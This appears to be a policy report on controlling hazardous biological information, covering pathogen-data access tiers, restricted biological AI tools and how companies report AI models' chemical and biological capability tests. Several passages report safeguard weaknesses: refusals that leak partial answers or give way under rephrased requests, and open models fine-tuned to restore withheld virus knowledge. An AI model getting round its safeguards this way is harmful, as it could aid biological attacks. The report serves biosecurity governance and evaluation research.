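The arrangement also avoids two of the problems that made redaction fail in 2012. The endowment pays for the work, so nobody has to persuade a government agency to fund it, and American freedom-of-information law applies to federal agencies, not to a non-profit organisation. Export controls might still complicate some requests from abroad, and Microsoft's account does not explain how IBBIS would handle them.

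It also does not report how many researchers have applied, how many IBBIS has approved or refused, or how long they waited. Without these numbers, it is hard to know whether the scheme gives researchers useful access. If IBBIS had approved nearly everyone within a week, its checks might be too weak. If it had approved nobody in a year, the restricted material would in practice be secret. The case shows that a leading journal will publish a paper on these terms. Microsoft believes the journal was the first to formally endorse such a system.

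The long delay was risky because someone else working with AI protein-design tools might have found the same weakness while the companies were still repairing it. Microsoft's account gives no sign that this happened, but an attacker who found the weakness would have had no reason to say so. The researchers could reduce this risk only by getting the repair out quickly.

### What made restriction workable?

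The Microsoft researchers had a custodian ready when their paper came out. In 2011, by contrast, the advisory board recommended private access before anyone had agreed to provide it. It then had a few months to find a custodian while scientists, politicians and journalists argued about the papers. Few organisations could have settled the legal questions, found the money and written rules for applicants in that time. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* acted as a custodian of sorts by promising to keep the sequence confidential, but a custodian also has to get the information to people who can test it. A rule requiring the journal to review the restriction every six months, whether or not an antidote existed, would probably have worked better than its open-ended promise.

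It also helped that there was a repair to distribute, and that companies could install the updated software without seeing the redesigned sequences that the old version missed. With H5N1, the hazardous information was part of the defence, because laboratories had to know which mutations to look for. The botulinum case falls in between, because antitoxin developers need the toxin or its sequence, but hospitals need only the drug and instructions for using it.

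Only a few people needed the full details of the screening weakness, mainly those who maintain the software and researchers who study it. But bird flu is a problem in many countries, so a useful arrangement for H5N1 would have had to include laboratories in many of them. If each approved laboratory had an independent 1% chance of leaking the details in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 5% with five laboratories, about 40% with 50, and over 99% with 500. Better security would reduce these figures, but when hundreds of laboratories need the details, managed access is likely to delay a leak rather than prevent one.

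Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. The Microsoft case had all of them and the H5N1 case had none, but the two also differed in other ways. The Microsoft researchers sought advice when hardly anyone knew what they had found, whereas Fouchier had described his result at a conference before the board saw his manuscript. Microsoft could also afford an endowment, which most university laboratories could not. The favourable account of Microsoft's scheme comes from one of the people who designed it.

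The botulinum case met only some of the conditions. Few laboratories needed the sequence, so a small group of approved users would have been enough, but there was no custodian to choose them and no new treatment to distribute. The restriction held in that the journal could keep its promise, but it slowed the discovery that the threat was different from what it had seemed. Having few potential users is therefore not enough if nobody is responsible for giving them access.

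A finding that a treatment fails against agents D and E would meet some of these conditions. Few laboratories can test antidotes to such agents, so only a small group needs the full results. If another existing drug works against D and E, there would be something to distribute. Health authorities could recommend that drug for all five agents without explaining why, and the details could come out once hospitals had stocked it. If no existing drug works, a restriction might have to last for many years while somebody develops one. A custodian would then need to get D and E to a second laboratory almost at once, in case the failure is another false alarm.

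## How would tiered access to research data work?

The bird flu mutations, the toxin's sequence and the redesigned proteins were hazardous because of what a reader could do with them. Some biologists now also worry about data that would be of little use to a reader but could give an AI model dangerous capabilities. Suppose a laboratory makes thousands of small changes to one protein of a virus and measures the effect of each. None of the changes makes the virus more dangerous, so an attacker who reads the results learns almost nothing. But an AI model trained on these results and many similar datasets may learn how such changes generally affect viruses. It could then predict the effects of untested changes, including dangerous ones.

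By contrast, an attacker can use the line about agents D and E immediately, but a single sentence is nearly useless for training a model.

Developers train biological AI models on genetic sequences, protein structures or laboratory measurements instead of ordinary text. A model that predicts how readily a new virus will spread can guide vaccine development. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) points out that somebody could also use it to help design a more harmful version of the virus.

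*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield, MacKnight and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a shortage of functional data is one of the things limiting these models. Functional data are measurements of what a gene or protein does, rather than its sequence or shape. They are expensive because they require experiments, whereas computing power and model code are getting easier to obtain. If the paper is right, functional data may be what an attacker would find hardest to replace.

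### Does leaving data out make a model less capable?

Developers deliberately left virus data out of two well-known models: ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which works with whole genomes. Evo 2's developers trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA but, according to Euronews (2026), left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms so that nobody could use the model to develop biological weapons.

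Both omissions had an effect. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how well variants of human viruses would thrive.

Some of the same researchers then checked whether the omission was easy to reverse. They fine-tuned Evo 2, continuing its training on a smaller set of data, here sequences from viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting human virus sequences that they had held back, and at recognising variants of the covid virus that escape immunity. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe the second ability as modest and conclude that leaving data out is not enough by itself.

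This is a good reason not to rely on developers leaving data out of training, at least for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But it also supports the view that data matter, since adding the missing kind of data restored some of the ability. The researchers could add it only because they could get the sequences.

The evidence has two large gaps. First, these tests measured prediction on a computer, which is a long way from making a dangerous virus, and a vaccine designer would want the same ability. Second, the tests involved sequences, most of which are already public, while Bloomfield and colleagues want the tightest controls on functional data. They cite no similar experiment in which developers removed functional data and measured the result. They assume that such data are especially important, but admit that several models predict from sequences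 alone how well viruses will thrive. They say their framework will need revising if models can learn enough from sequences.

According to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, some other experts doubt that leaving out pathogen data would limit dangerous abilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Chan and colleagues describe how scientists used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked in the laboratory. Evo 2's developers had not removed that kind of virus from its training data, so the result doesn't show what the model could do without relevant data. No published study has yet shown an AI system designing a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory.

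### The Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the most worrying data before developers can get them. The idea grew out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, according to Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Scaling Laws*. More than 100 researchers at the meeting endorsed some form of data control. The proposal sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by what a model could learn from them. The name resembles that of the biosafety levels laboratories use for physical precautions, but the two scales don't correspond.

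| Level | What a model could learn | Access condition | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help to trace leaks |
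| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval for a particular use | Analysis inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes possible pandemic viruses worse than their known natural forms | Screening in advance | The same environment, with stricter identity checks and fuller records |

Each level keeps the safeguards of the level below and adds more. In a secure research environment, approved users analyse data on a protected computer system and take away only results that somebody has checked. Bloomfield and colleagues don't specify what "pre-screening" for BDL-4 would involve, so it might mean a background check, a review of the project or both.

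BDL-3 matters most for countermeasure research because it includes data on resistance to treatment. If agents A to E were human viruses, and the laboratory had measured the treatment against thousands of variants of each, its dataset would belong in BDL-3. If they were bacteria or chemicals, the dataset would fall into BDL-0, because every restricted level concerns viruses. Even data on anthrax would remain open under the current levels. Bloomfield and colleagues call their list of data types preliminary, so a later version might cover more.

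### Who would classify the data, and who would hear appeals?

Under the proposal, the US Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would base its rules on verifiable criteria, such as the virus family, the characteristics an experiment measures and the amount of data it will produce. The rules would apply only to new data and would bind privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants.

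The lead researcher would choose a level before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would then review the choice by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the more worrying kinds of experiment itself. Researchers could appeal decisions to an independent body, much as people can now appeal US Environmental Protection Agency decisions to a tribunal.

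Suppose a laboratory plans to test a new drug against many variants of a human virus. The board's tool rates the data BDL-3. The lead researcher thinks this is too strict, but the committee accepts the rating and her appeal fails. She can still do the experiments, but she has to put the data in a secure research environment. A drug developer who wants to use the data must then prove his identity, get approval for his project and send his code to the environment. A checker reads his results before he receives them. If he trains a model there, he may not be able to take it out, because Bloomfield and colleagues would bar the export of parameters from models trained on high-hazard data.

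The deadlines and appeals are a response to problems at NIH, whose committees control access to many people's genetic data. These committees can take months to decide, and their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at unpopular research. Bloomfield and colleagues also think an agency that funds scientists is badly placed to referee them.

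Under the BDL system, the researcher and, in many cases, a committee of colleagues would still make the first decision. Both would usually find BDL-0 more convenient, so the board would probably need to check a random sample of their decisions, including those nobody appealed.

### Restricting the tools instead

Carter and Butchello's framework, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative published in January 2026, restricts biological AI tools instead of data. It has four risk levels. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact might be at level 1, while a model trained on dangerous pathogens and tested against new laboratory data might be at level 4.

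The conditions also depend on how people use the tool. Anyone could download a level 1 tool. At level 2, users who wanted to download the whole model would confirm an email address or phone number and show an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. At level 3, they would also need a reason for using the tool, stronger proof of identity, and some evidence, such as publications, that they belonged to the scientific community. At level 4, they would need a specific project, which the developer might confirm by checking grant documents or contacting a colleague.

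A user who ran the tool through an online interface on the developer's computers would only have to meet the conditions for downloading a tool one level lower. Carter and Butchello consider online use safer because the developer can watch for unusual requests and keep the built-in safeguards in place. Once people download an open model, they can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't get it back. Online use can also suit scientists who lack the computers or technical skill to run a model themselves.

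The two frameworks depend on each other. Restricting a finished tool achieves little if its code and training data are public, because a competent user with enough computing power can build an equivalent. If the most hazardous data are restricted, developers can release more models openly, because other people will have less to fine-tune them with. One person interviewed for Carter and Butchello's framework described biological AI tools as simply a condensed form of their training data.

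Many tools are already beyond anyone's control. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that covered 1,107 biological AI tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. The assessors classed some tools as potentially dangerous, and 61.5% of those were fully open-source. They found no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how easy it was to get.

Academic developers also have little reason to change this. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, says it took years to persuade these committees to value open-source software, and that most still wouldn't count a managed release as a comparable contribution. Restricting a tool also costs money, since somebody has to run it and check the users for as long as it remains available. Carter and Butchello want funders to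 offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow suitable access procedures.

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose three tiers of user checks modelled on banks' rules for preventing money laundering. They argue that filtering requests or results works badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new design will do. Checking users doesn't require that prediction, though an approved user could still misuse the tool.

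### Checking a list without reading it

Sometimes people need an answer from hazardous data but don't need to see the data. For example, DNA companies check whether orders contain dangerous sequences. Publishing the list of those sequences could help an attacker, and customers may not want to reveal their orders, which can be trade secrets.

SecureDNA, a free screening system, is designed to protect both the customer's order and the list of hazards. The DNA maker's computer cuts an order into short pieces and disguises each one. Several servers, each with part of a secret key, then help turn the pieces into codes without being able to read them. The system compares these codes with a list of hazards encoded the same way and reports any match. Its designers tested it on 67 million letters of DNA from providers in the United States, Europe and China.

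This works partly because there are too many possible questions for anyone to copy the list by trying them all. SecureDNA checks orders as short as 30 letters, and with four possible letters in each position, there are 4^30 sequences of that length, about a billion billion. The operators still have to limit how many questions each user can ask.

The same method would not protect the five-agent results. Anyone who could ask whether the treatment worked against a particular agent would have the whole table after five questions. Yes-or-no answers wouldn't help a drug developer much either, because they don't explain why the treatment failed. Private querying is therefore better suited to screening than to research.

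### What can health records teach?

Scientists already accept restrictions on data about patients. NIH's All of Us programme, which collects health and genetic data from volunteers, has three tiers of access. The public tier shows summary statistics to anyone. The registered tier lets approved researchers study individual records with identifying details removed or altered. The controlled tier adds genetic data and more detailed records, and researchers must meet further requirements to use it.

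OpenSAFELY, an English platform for studying electronic health records, gives researchers even less direct access. Researchers send their code to the platform, which runs it on the data and returns only results that have passed a check. They never see the patients' records. Bloomfield and colleagues cite OpenSAFELY and similar systems in Wales and the United States as evidence that secure research environments can serve many users without making the data useless. They acknowledge that these systems have not had to handle large-scale AI training, which would need far more computing power.

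A version of the BDL proposal in *Science*, quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), compares its limits to privacy rules: "Scientists broadly accept data-access limitations to protect privacy." But privacy rules protect the people in the data, whereas these rules would protect everyone else, so some of the privacy precedents are less useful.

Staff can remove a patient's name and address from a record and keep most of its medical value. They can't remove the hazard from data on a treatment-resistant virus in the same way, because the resistance is also the reason for studying it. Patients can also agree to share their own records, but nobody can consent for all the people a pandemic might kill.

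Checking results would be harder too. In a health database, a checker can look for tables covering so few patients that a reader might recognise one. A table that averages thousands of measurements is usually safe for privacy, but in virus research the average might be the hazardous finding. The checker would need to understand both the biology and how somebody might misuse it, and few people understand both.

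If one country is careless with hazardous virus data, people in any country could also be harmed. By contrast, a leak from an English health database would mostly harm English patients, who would complain to the government that set the rules.

### Objections and replies

Access rules could do the most harm at the start of an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same University of Virginia academic, examines early 2020. Scientists openly shared the virus's first genome on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Moderna and BioNTech were using early data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research on how the virus entered cells and escaped antibodies might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4.

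Bloomfield and colleagues reply that governments should lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would be, and an expert panel would have had to decide before it had good evidence. It might be better to keep data on newly discovered human viruses open unless the panel votes to restrict them. This would release some hazardous data about viruses that never spread widely, but researchers wouldn't have to wait for the panel's decision during an outbreak.

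Another problem is that so much virus data is already online. The proposal doesn't try to recall it. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu says legitimate researchers should have access to sensitive data, but she objects to posting it online where anyone can download it without leaving a trace.

Restricting only new data makes sense if models will learn much more from it than from existing data. There is some reason to expect this. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises a chapter of a National Academies report, says that good, well-organised datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. In *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, Aveggio, Carter and colleagues (2026) think this scarcity may currently make it less likely that an AI tool could produce a catastrophic agent, and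 they expect the risk to grow as the data improve. But if existing sequences turn out to be enough to build dangerous models, the rules would burden researchers and prevent very little.

Tiered access could disadvantage researchers in poorer countries more than others. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour established, wealthy institutions, so a capable scientist at a new, little-known laboratory with few publications may look suspicious. They recommend flexible criteria, and some of the people they interviewed wanted human reviewers and free or cheap access. The *Science* version also says that biosecurity rules should not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations.

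These replies are sensible, but the people who run the system would have to pay for them. Human review takes longer than automatically checking an email address, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect users to help cover the secure platform's running costs. Some researchers may also distrust whoever runs the platform. Carter and Butchello report that foreign scientists might find it difficult to use one run by the US government, and that some scientists fear that revealing their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

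Like any restricted data bank, a central store would also be an attractive target for thieves. The usual reply is that users of a secure environment can't download the data, and that access logs and fake records can reveal an intruder. Aveggio and colleagues suggest spreading data across a network. For less sensitive data, download limits can help. If a store held one million records and let each user download 1,000 a day, copying all of them from one account would take almost three years.

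Some of these safeguards are not ready. Bloomfield and colleagues say that hidden marks are hard to preserve once somebody edits the data. Recognising users by how they type would take months of tracking each person, and keeping sensitive data hidden throughout a research project may be impossible. None of these safeguards would stop approved users from remembering what they had learned. A store with imperfect security can still be better than open publication, which would let a thief get the data without breaking in. It would be worse only if it brought together valuable data that would otherwise have stayed scattered or unpublished.

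The classifications may be too vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older American policy for asking scientists what they could "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment, but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. They expect the board to turn these definitions into objective rules that specify virus families, types of data and quantities.

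Clear rules, however, can miss large datasets that are published in parts. If the board restricted datasets with more than 10,000 measurements, five laboratories could each publish 9,000, and a developer could combine them into a set of 45,000. The board could lower the limit, but then it would restrict many small, harmless studies. It could also count related datasets together, but somebody would have to decide which ones were related, and the rule was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

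All of these replies assume that other countries will cooperate. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Otherwise a laboratory elsewhere could publish data that American scientists had restricted. A government could also train models on data it kept to itself. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that outsiders can't easily evaluate what such data would add to a model's abilities.

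### What have governments and repositories adopted?

By early October 2026, there was no public sign that any government or major repository had adopted the Biosecurity Data Levels. In August, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues were still making recommendations on biological data governance in *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026).

The US government has concentrated on experiments. A policy dated 20 July 2026 bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. The ban covers work that could make a biological agent more harmful, including by making it resistant to treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. Some potentially dangerous work can still get federal funding after extra review. The policy may reduce the amount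 of BDL-4 data that scientists produce with federal money, but that is different from deciding who may read the data.

The policy also moves away from lists of particular agents towards a broader judgement of risk, which makes it harder to evade by choosing an unlisted agent. Bloomfield and colleagues, by contrast, want data rules to become more specific, so that scientists and committees have less to argue about. A laboratory under both systems might therefore have to make a broad judgement about its experiment and then apply a precise rule to the results.

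NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August with comments due by 19 October, contains a draft biosafety policy that would extend the agency's existing guidelines for genetic engineering to all biohazards. The draft mainly covers safe laboratory practice, not access to data.

Repositories and developers have gone further on their own, though mostly with light checks. GISAID, a widely used database of influenza and other virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms, which is close to what BDL-1 would require. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of its protein model AlphaFold 3 online, but reserves the downloadable model for academic and other non-commercial users. Commercial interests partly explain that arrangement, so it is weak evidence that developers will accept similar limits for security alone.

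The IBBIS scheme for the DNA-screening data is a clearer case of access tiers set up for security, but it covers the material from only one study. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a shared platform for its biological AI tools. Carter and Butchello think a funder like this could check users more easily than an outsider could, because it already knows many of the researchers it funds.

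## What does a published test of an AI model's dangerous capabilities reveal?

A company that tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities has more to worry about in publishing the results when the model does well, whereas the laboratory that tested a treatment against agents A to E had to worry about publishing the treatment's failures.

Companies usually publish the results in a model report when they release the model. The tests are part of the companies' safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

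### How do developers test a model?

Testers first decide who might misuse the model, what that person would try to make and what help they would need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a small group with about $15,000, no more than undergraduate science degrees and no specialised laboratory skills. A model that explains basic techniques clearly could help this group a great deal but be useless to a professional virologist.

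Testers then write tasks that stand in for the help such people would need. The most common test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a person or a computer can mark. Testers may also ask experts to try to get harmful help out of the model (red teaming), or have the model carry out a job with software tools. In an uplift study, they compare people who have the model with people who don't.

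The Virology Capabilities Test is a widely used benchmark from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks. Its 322 questions are about practical problems in a virology laboratory. They leave out overtly hazardous material, so they test skills that both vaccine researchers and attackers need.

Testers first try to get the model to do its best, which is known as elicitation. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers gave it poor instructions, or that it refused to answer. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's testers tried several sets of instructions in each subject and reported the highest score. SecureBio tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 without the filter that normally blocks hazardous biology.

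Refusals make scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 45% if the testers count refusals as wrong and 75% if they leave them out. The higher figure is closer to what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards, but it may be too high, because the refused questions may be harder than the rest.

Finally, the testers compare the model's score with a baseline, such as experts' scores. The later of the two GPT-5.5 versions scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every expert who had taken it, although the experts often answered only some of the questions. A reader who saw only the 52% might conclude that the model knew little virology, because that would be a poor mark in most exams.

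Companies may also set a threshold in advance. A model that fails a test much easier than real laboratory work probably can't help much with that work, but passing the test shows much less. Easy tests are therefore useful for clearing weak models but become less so as models improve.

### What could each reader learn?

| Part of the report | An outside reader | A rival developer | An attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
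| Threat description | Whether the tests fit the danger | Which dangers to test for | Which routes worry the experts |
| Tasks and answers | How hard and how relevant the test is | Ideas for better tests, or questions to train on | Which steps matter, and perhaps how to do them |
| Scores | Whether the company's conclusion follows | How its own model compares | Which model is worth trying |
| Preparation of the model | Whether the testers tried hard enough | How to get more out of its own model | How to get more out of this one |
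| Tasks the model failed | What help it can't yet give | Where models still need work | Which of its advice to distrust |
| Safeguards | What would prevent misuse | Which protections work | What they would have to get past, and where it is weak |

The model's failures are mostly reassuring, and publishing them tells an attacker little except not to rely on the model for certain things. Failures of its safeguards are much closer to the line about D and E, because they show where a defence doesn't work.

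Publishing a model's test scores is less hazardous than it looks if the model is already on sale, because an attacker can ask it questions directly. But a high score could still save an attacker from having to try several models, or persuade someone who had not considered using a model to try one.

SecureBio's account of its GPT-5.5 tests shows how a tester can report weak safeguards without giving instructions for defeating them. SecureBio warns that the model's refusals sometimes contained part of the answer, and that some weakened when testers changed the request. It printed one refusal with the harmful aim and the correct answers replaced by general descriptions in square brackets. Readers learn that counting refusals overstates how well the safeguards work. The account also gives attackers a reason to think persisting may be worthwhile, but it doesn't give them the answers.

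A description of how testers prepared the model might help an attacker, but it could also help a rival company improve its own product. If a company leaves the description out, outsiders can't tell whether security or commercial advantage was the main reason. The same doubt arose about the laboratory that held the only samples of the supposedly new botulinum toxin.

### A standard for reporting the tests

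In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Reports that follow it describe different tests under the same headings. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so red teaming and uplift studies would need further rules.

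STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. Most have a minimum requirement worth half a point and a fuller requirement worth one point. The table gives one criterion from each category.

| Category | Number of criteria | Example of a minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability tested and the threat it relates to | Why the test suits that threat |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions | How the testers chose them, if they used only part of a longer test |
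| Model elicitation | 3 | A list of the methods used to get the model's best performance | Enough detail to judge the effort, including limits on time or computing |
| Model performance | 3 | A margin of uncertainty around the score | How many times the testers ran the test |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How many people took the test, and their qualifications | How the testers recruited them |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion | Whether the company recorded this in advance |

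No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, a multiple-choice test doesn't need an account of how graders marked essays, and a test with a human comparison doesn't need a reason for lacking one. A multiple-choice test that people have also taken has to meet 20 criteria.

In the last category, companies have to state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. Companies might find these disclosures uncomfortable, but a reader would want to know if the team had two days, or if half of it thought the model was too dangerous to release.

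All the evidence has to be in the model report itself, so a company gets no credit for a human comparison published only in the benchmark's original paper. This makes reports longer, but without it a reader might have to assemble the evidence from a dozen documents.

STREAM measures only how well a company describes its tests. A report could earn full marks by clearly describing a badly designed test, or a test of a model that nobody should release. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

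They also wrote a rule for details too hazardous to print. A company may leave them out without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and says so in the report. The independent party must provide a statement about what it saw. For sample questions, the company can black out the sensitive parts and print the rest.

This is a form of managed access with very few approved users. It should work well for questions that an expert can answer without repeating the details, such as whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. It works less well when the reader needs to see the material. McCaslin and colleagues' example of a redacted question omits the organism, the change being asked about and nearly all of a long answer. A reader can tell roughly how difficult the task is but can't check whether the official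 answer is right.

### How did real reports score?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These three reports were among the most detailed available at the time.

OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. Sixteen of the STREAM criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the companies, so each company could have improved its report considerably by copying the others.

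No report met the remaining seven criteria. None printed a sample question, fully described how the testers had prepared the model, or stated what results would have led the company to a different conclusion about risk. The danger of misuse could explain why the questions and some of the preparation were left out. It is a much weaker reason for not stating what results would have changed the conclusion, since a company can usually say "we would have changed our minds if the model had beaten the experts on these four tests" without helping anybody build a weapon.

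Reed and colleagues also show how much a missing detail can change a reader's conclusion. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests, and the new model did somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and was roughly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is biased in the model's favor because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

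OpenAI's report used an easier version of the same virology test, which hid o3's improvement over an older model, o1. In that version the model picks one correct answer, and both models scored 59%. When SecureBio later asked the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio's recommendation came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but a sentence about the limits of the easier format would have helped.

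The three people who did this scoring had also helped to write STREAM. The companies had published their reports before the standard existed, so the low scores don't show that anybody ignored it. Two of the scorers usually scored each test separately before all three discussed it. They also sent the results to the companies for comment, but they say that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements.

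An assessment from the same summer suggests how much such judgements can vary. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated the detail in Anthropic's chemical and biological reporting as high and in Google DeepMind's as moderate, and found no chemical or biological tests for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. It credited Google DeepMind with some comparison to people, but Reed and colleagues found none in the benchmark results. The two assessments may have counted different things, and both looked at reports that are now more than a year old.

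### A trial with 153 beginners

Benchmarks measure what a model knows, but a beginner still has to ask the right questions and carry out the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with this work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

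Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the models did not appear to help.

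But nine successes in total are too few to show whether AI helped. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would have been, or raising it to 2.6 times that level. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

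Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, though it passed among people who attended nearly every session. However, Hong and colleagues tested several tasks separately, which raises the chance of a fluke, and did not adjust for this. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group at 21 of them.

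After seeing how few people had succeeded, they also designed an analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect therefore looks unlikely for these models and these beginners, but a small one is quite possible.

The models had already beaten experts on written biology tests, so the trial suggests that such tests overstate how much a model helps a beginner. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching somebody handle cells teaches more than reading about it. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and the AI group became less confident over time that the models were helping.

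An attacker might do better than these participants, who had four hours of training in using AI and could work on the tasks only during sessions. But the trial was easier than an attack in other ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the steps into one project. The models are also out of date. On SecureBio's virology test, o3, which was used in the trial, scored 44%, while the early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52%. Whether that difference would help anyone doing laboratory work is unknown.

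Hong and colleagues could publish a great deal because they designed the tasks to be harmless. They used safe materials and chose stages that didn't connect, so finishing all of them would not produce anything dangerous. Their paper gives the standard for success on every task, and they released their analysis code and plans. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security reviewed the risks of publishing and approved publication.

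Two of the funders each had a representative on that board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, whose members have an interest in finding that their products give attackers little help. Hong and colleagues limited the scope for bias by registering the main measure before the trial began, and the assessors did not know which group had produced the work.

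An attacker would find mostly discouraging information in the paper. It shows which kinds of task most beginners fail at, and that the models often made mistakes on one of them. A determined group could use this to decide which skills to recruit, though an experienced biologist could probably have told them the same thing.

### What did companies disclose in 2026?

Meta's report, dated May 2026, covers Code World Model, a fairly small open-weight model for writing software. The company divided its chemical and biological tests into three groups: public benchmarks, private tests of knowledge with both good and harmful uses, and private tests of work directly related to harmful agents.

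For the most sensitive group of questions, outside experts listed the laboratory work that an attack would require, then replaced the dangerous agents with proxies, which are less harmful organisms with similar properties. Meta published the number of questions, their format and the scores, but not the questions themselves or the names of the proxies. It described the group as "high risk", which suggests why it withheld those details.

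Outsiders can check Meta's public results fairly thoroughly, because anyone can download the model and the report gives the settings, but they have to take the private results on trust. The two sets of results are consistent, since Code World Model did about as well as three other open-weight models, or worse, on nearly all of the tests. This agreement gives some reason to believe the private scores.

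Meta concluded that releasing Code World Model would add no serious risk beyond what was already available. That may be right, but the conclusion depends on the capabilities of other models as well as this one. Code World Model scored about the same as human experts on three private tests, and the models it was compared with mostly scored higher. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model only with the last can hide a dangerous rise in the capabilities of all of them.

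The report also leaves out a test that matters for an open-weight model. Meta assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in AI, so it did not retrain the model to remove its safeguards or add harmful knowledge. But anyone who downloads the model can try this, as researchers did with Evo 2. Meta states this limitation and says it intends to explore such tests.

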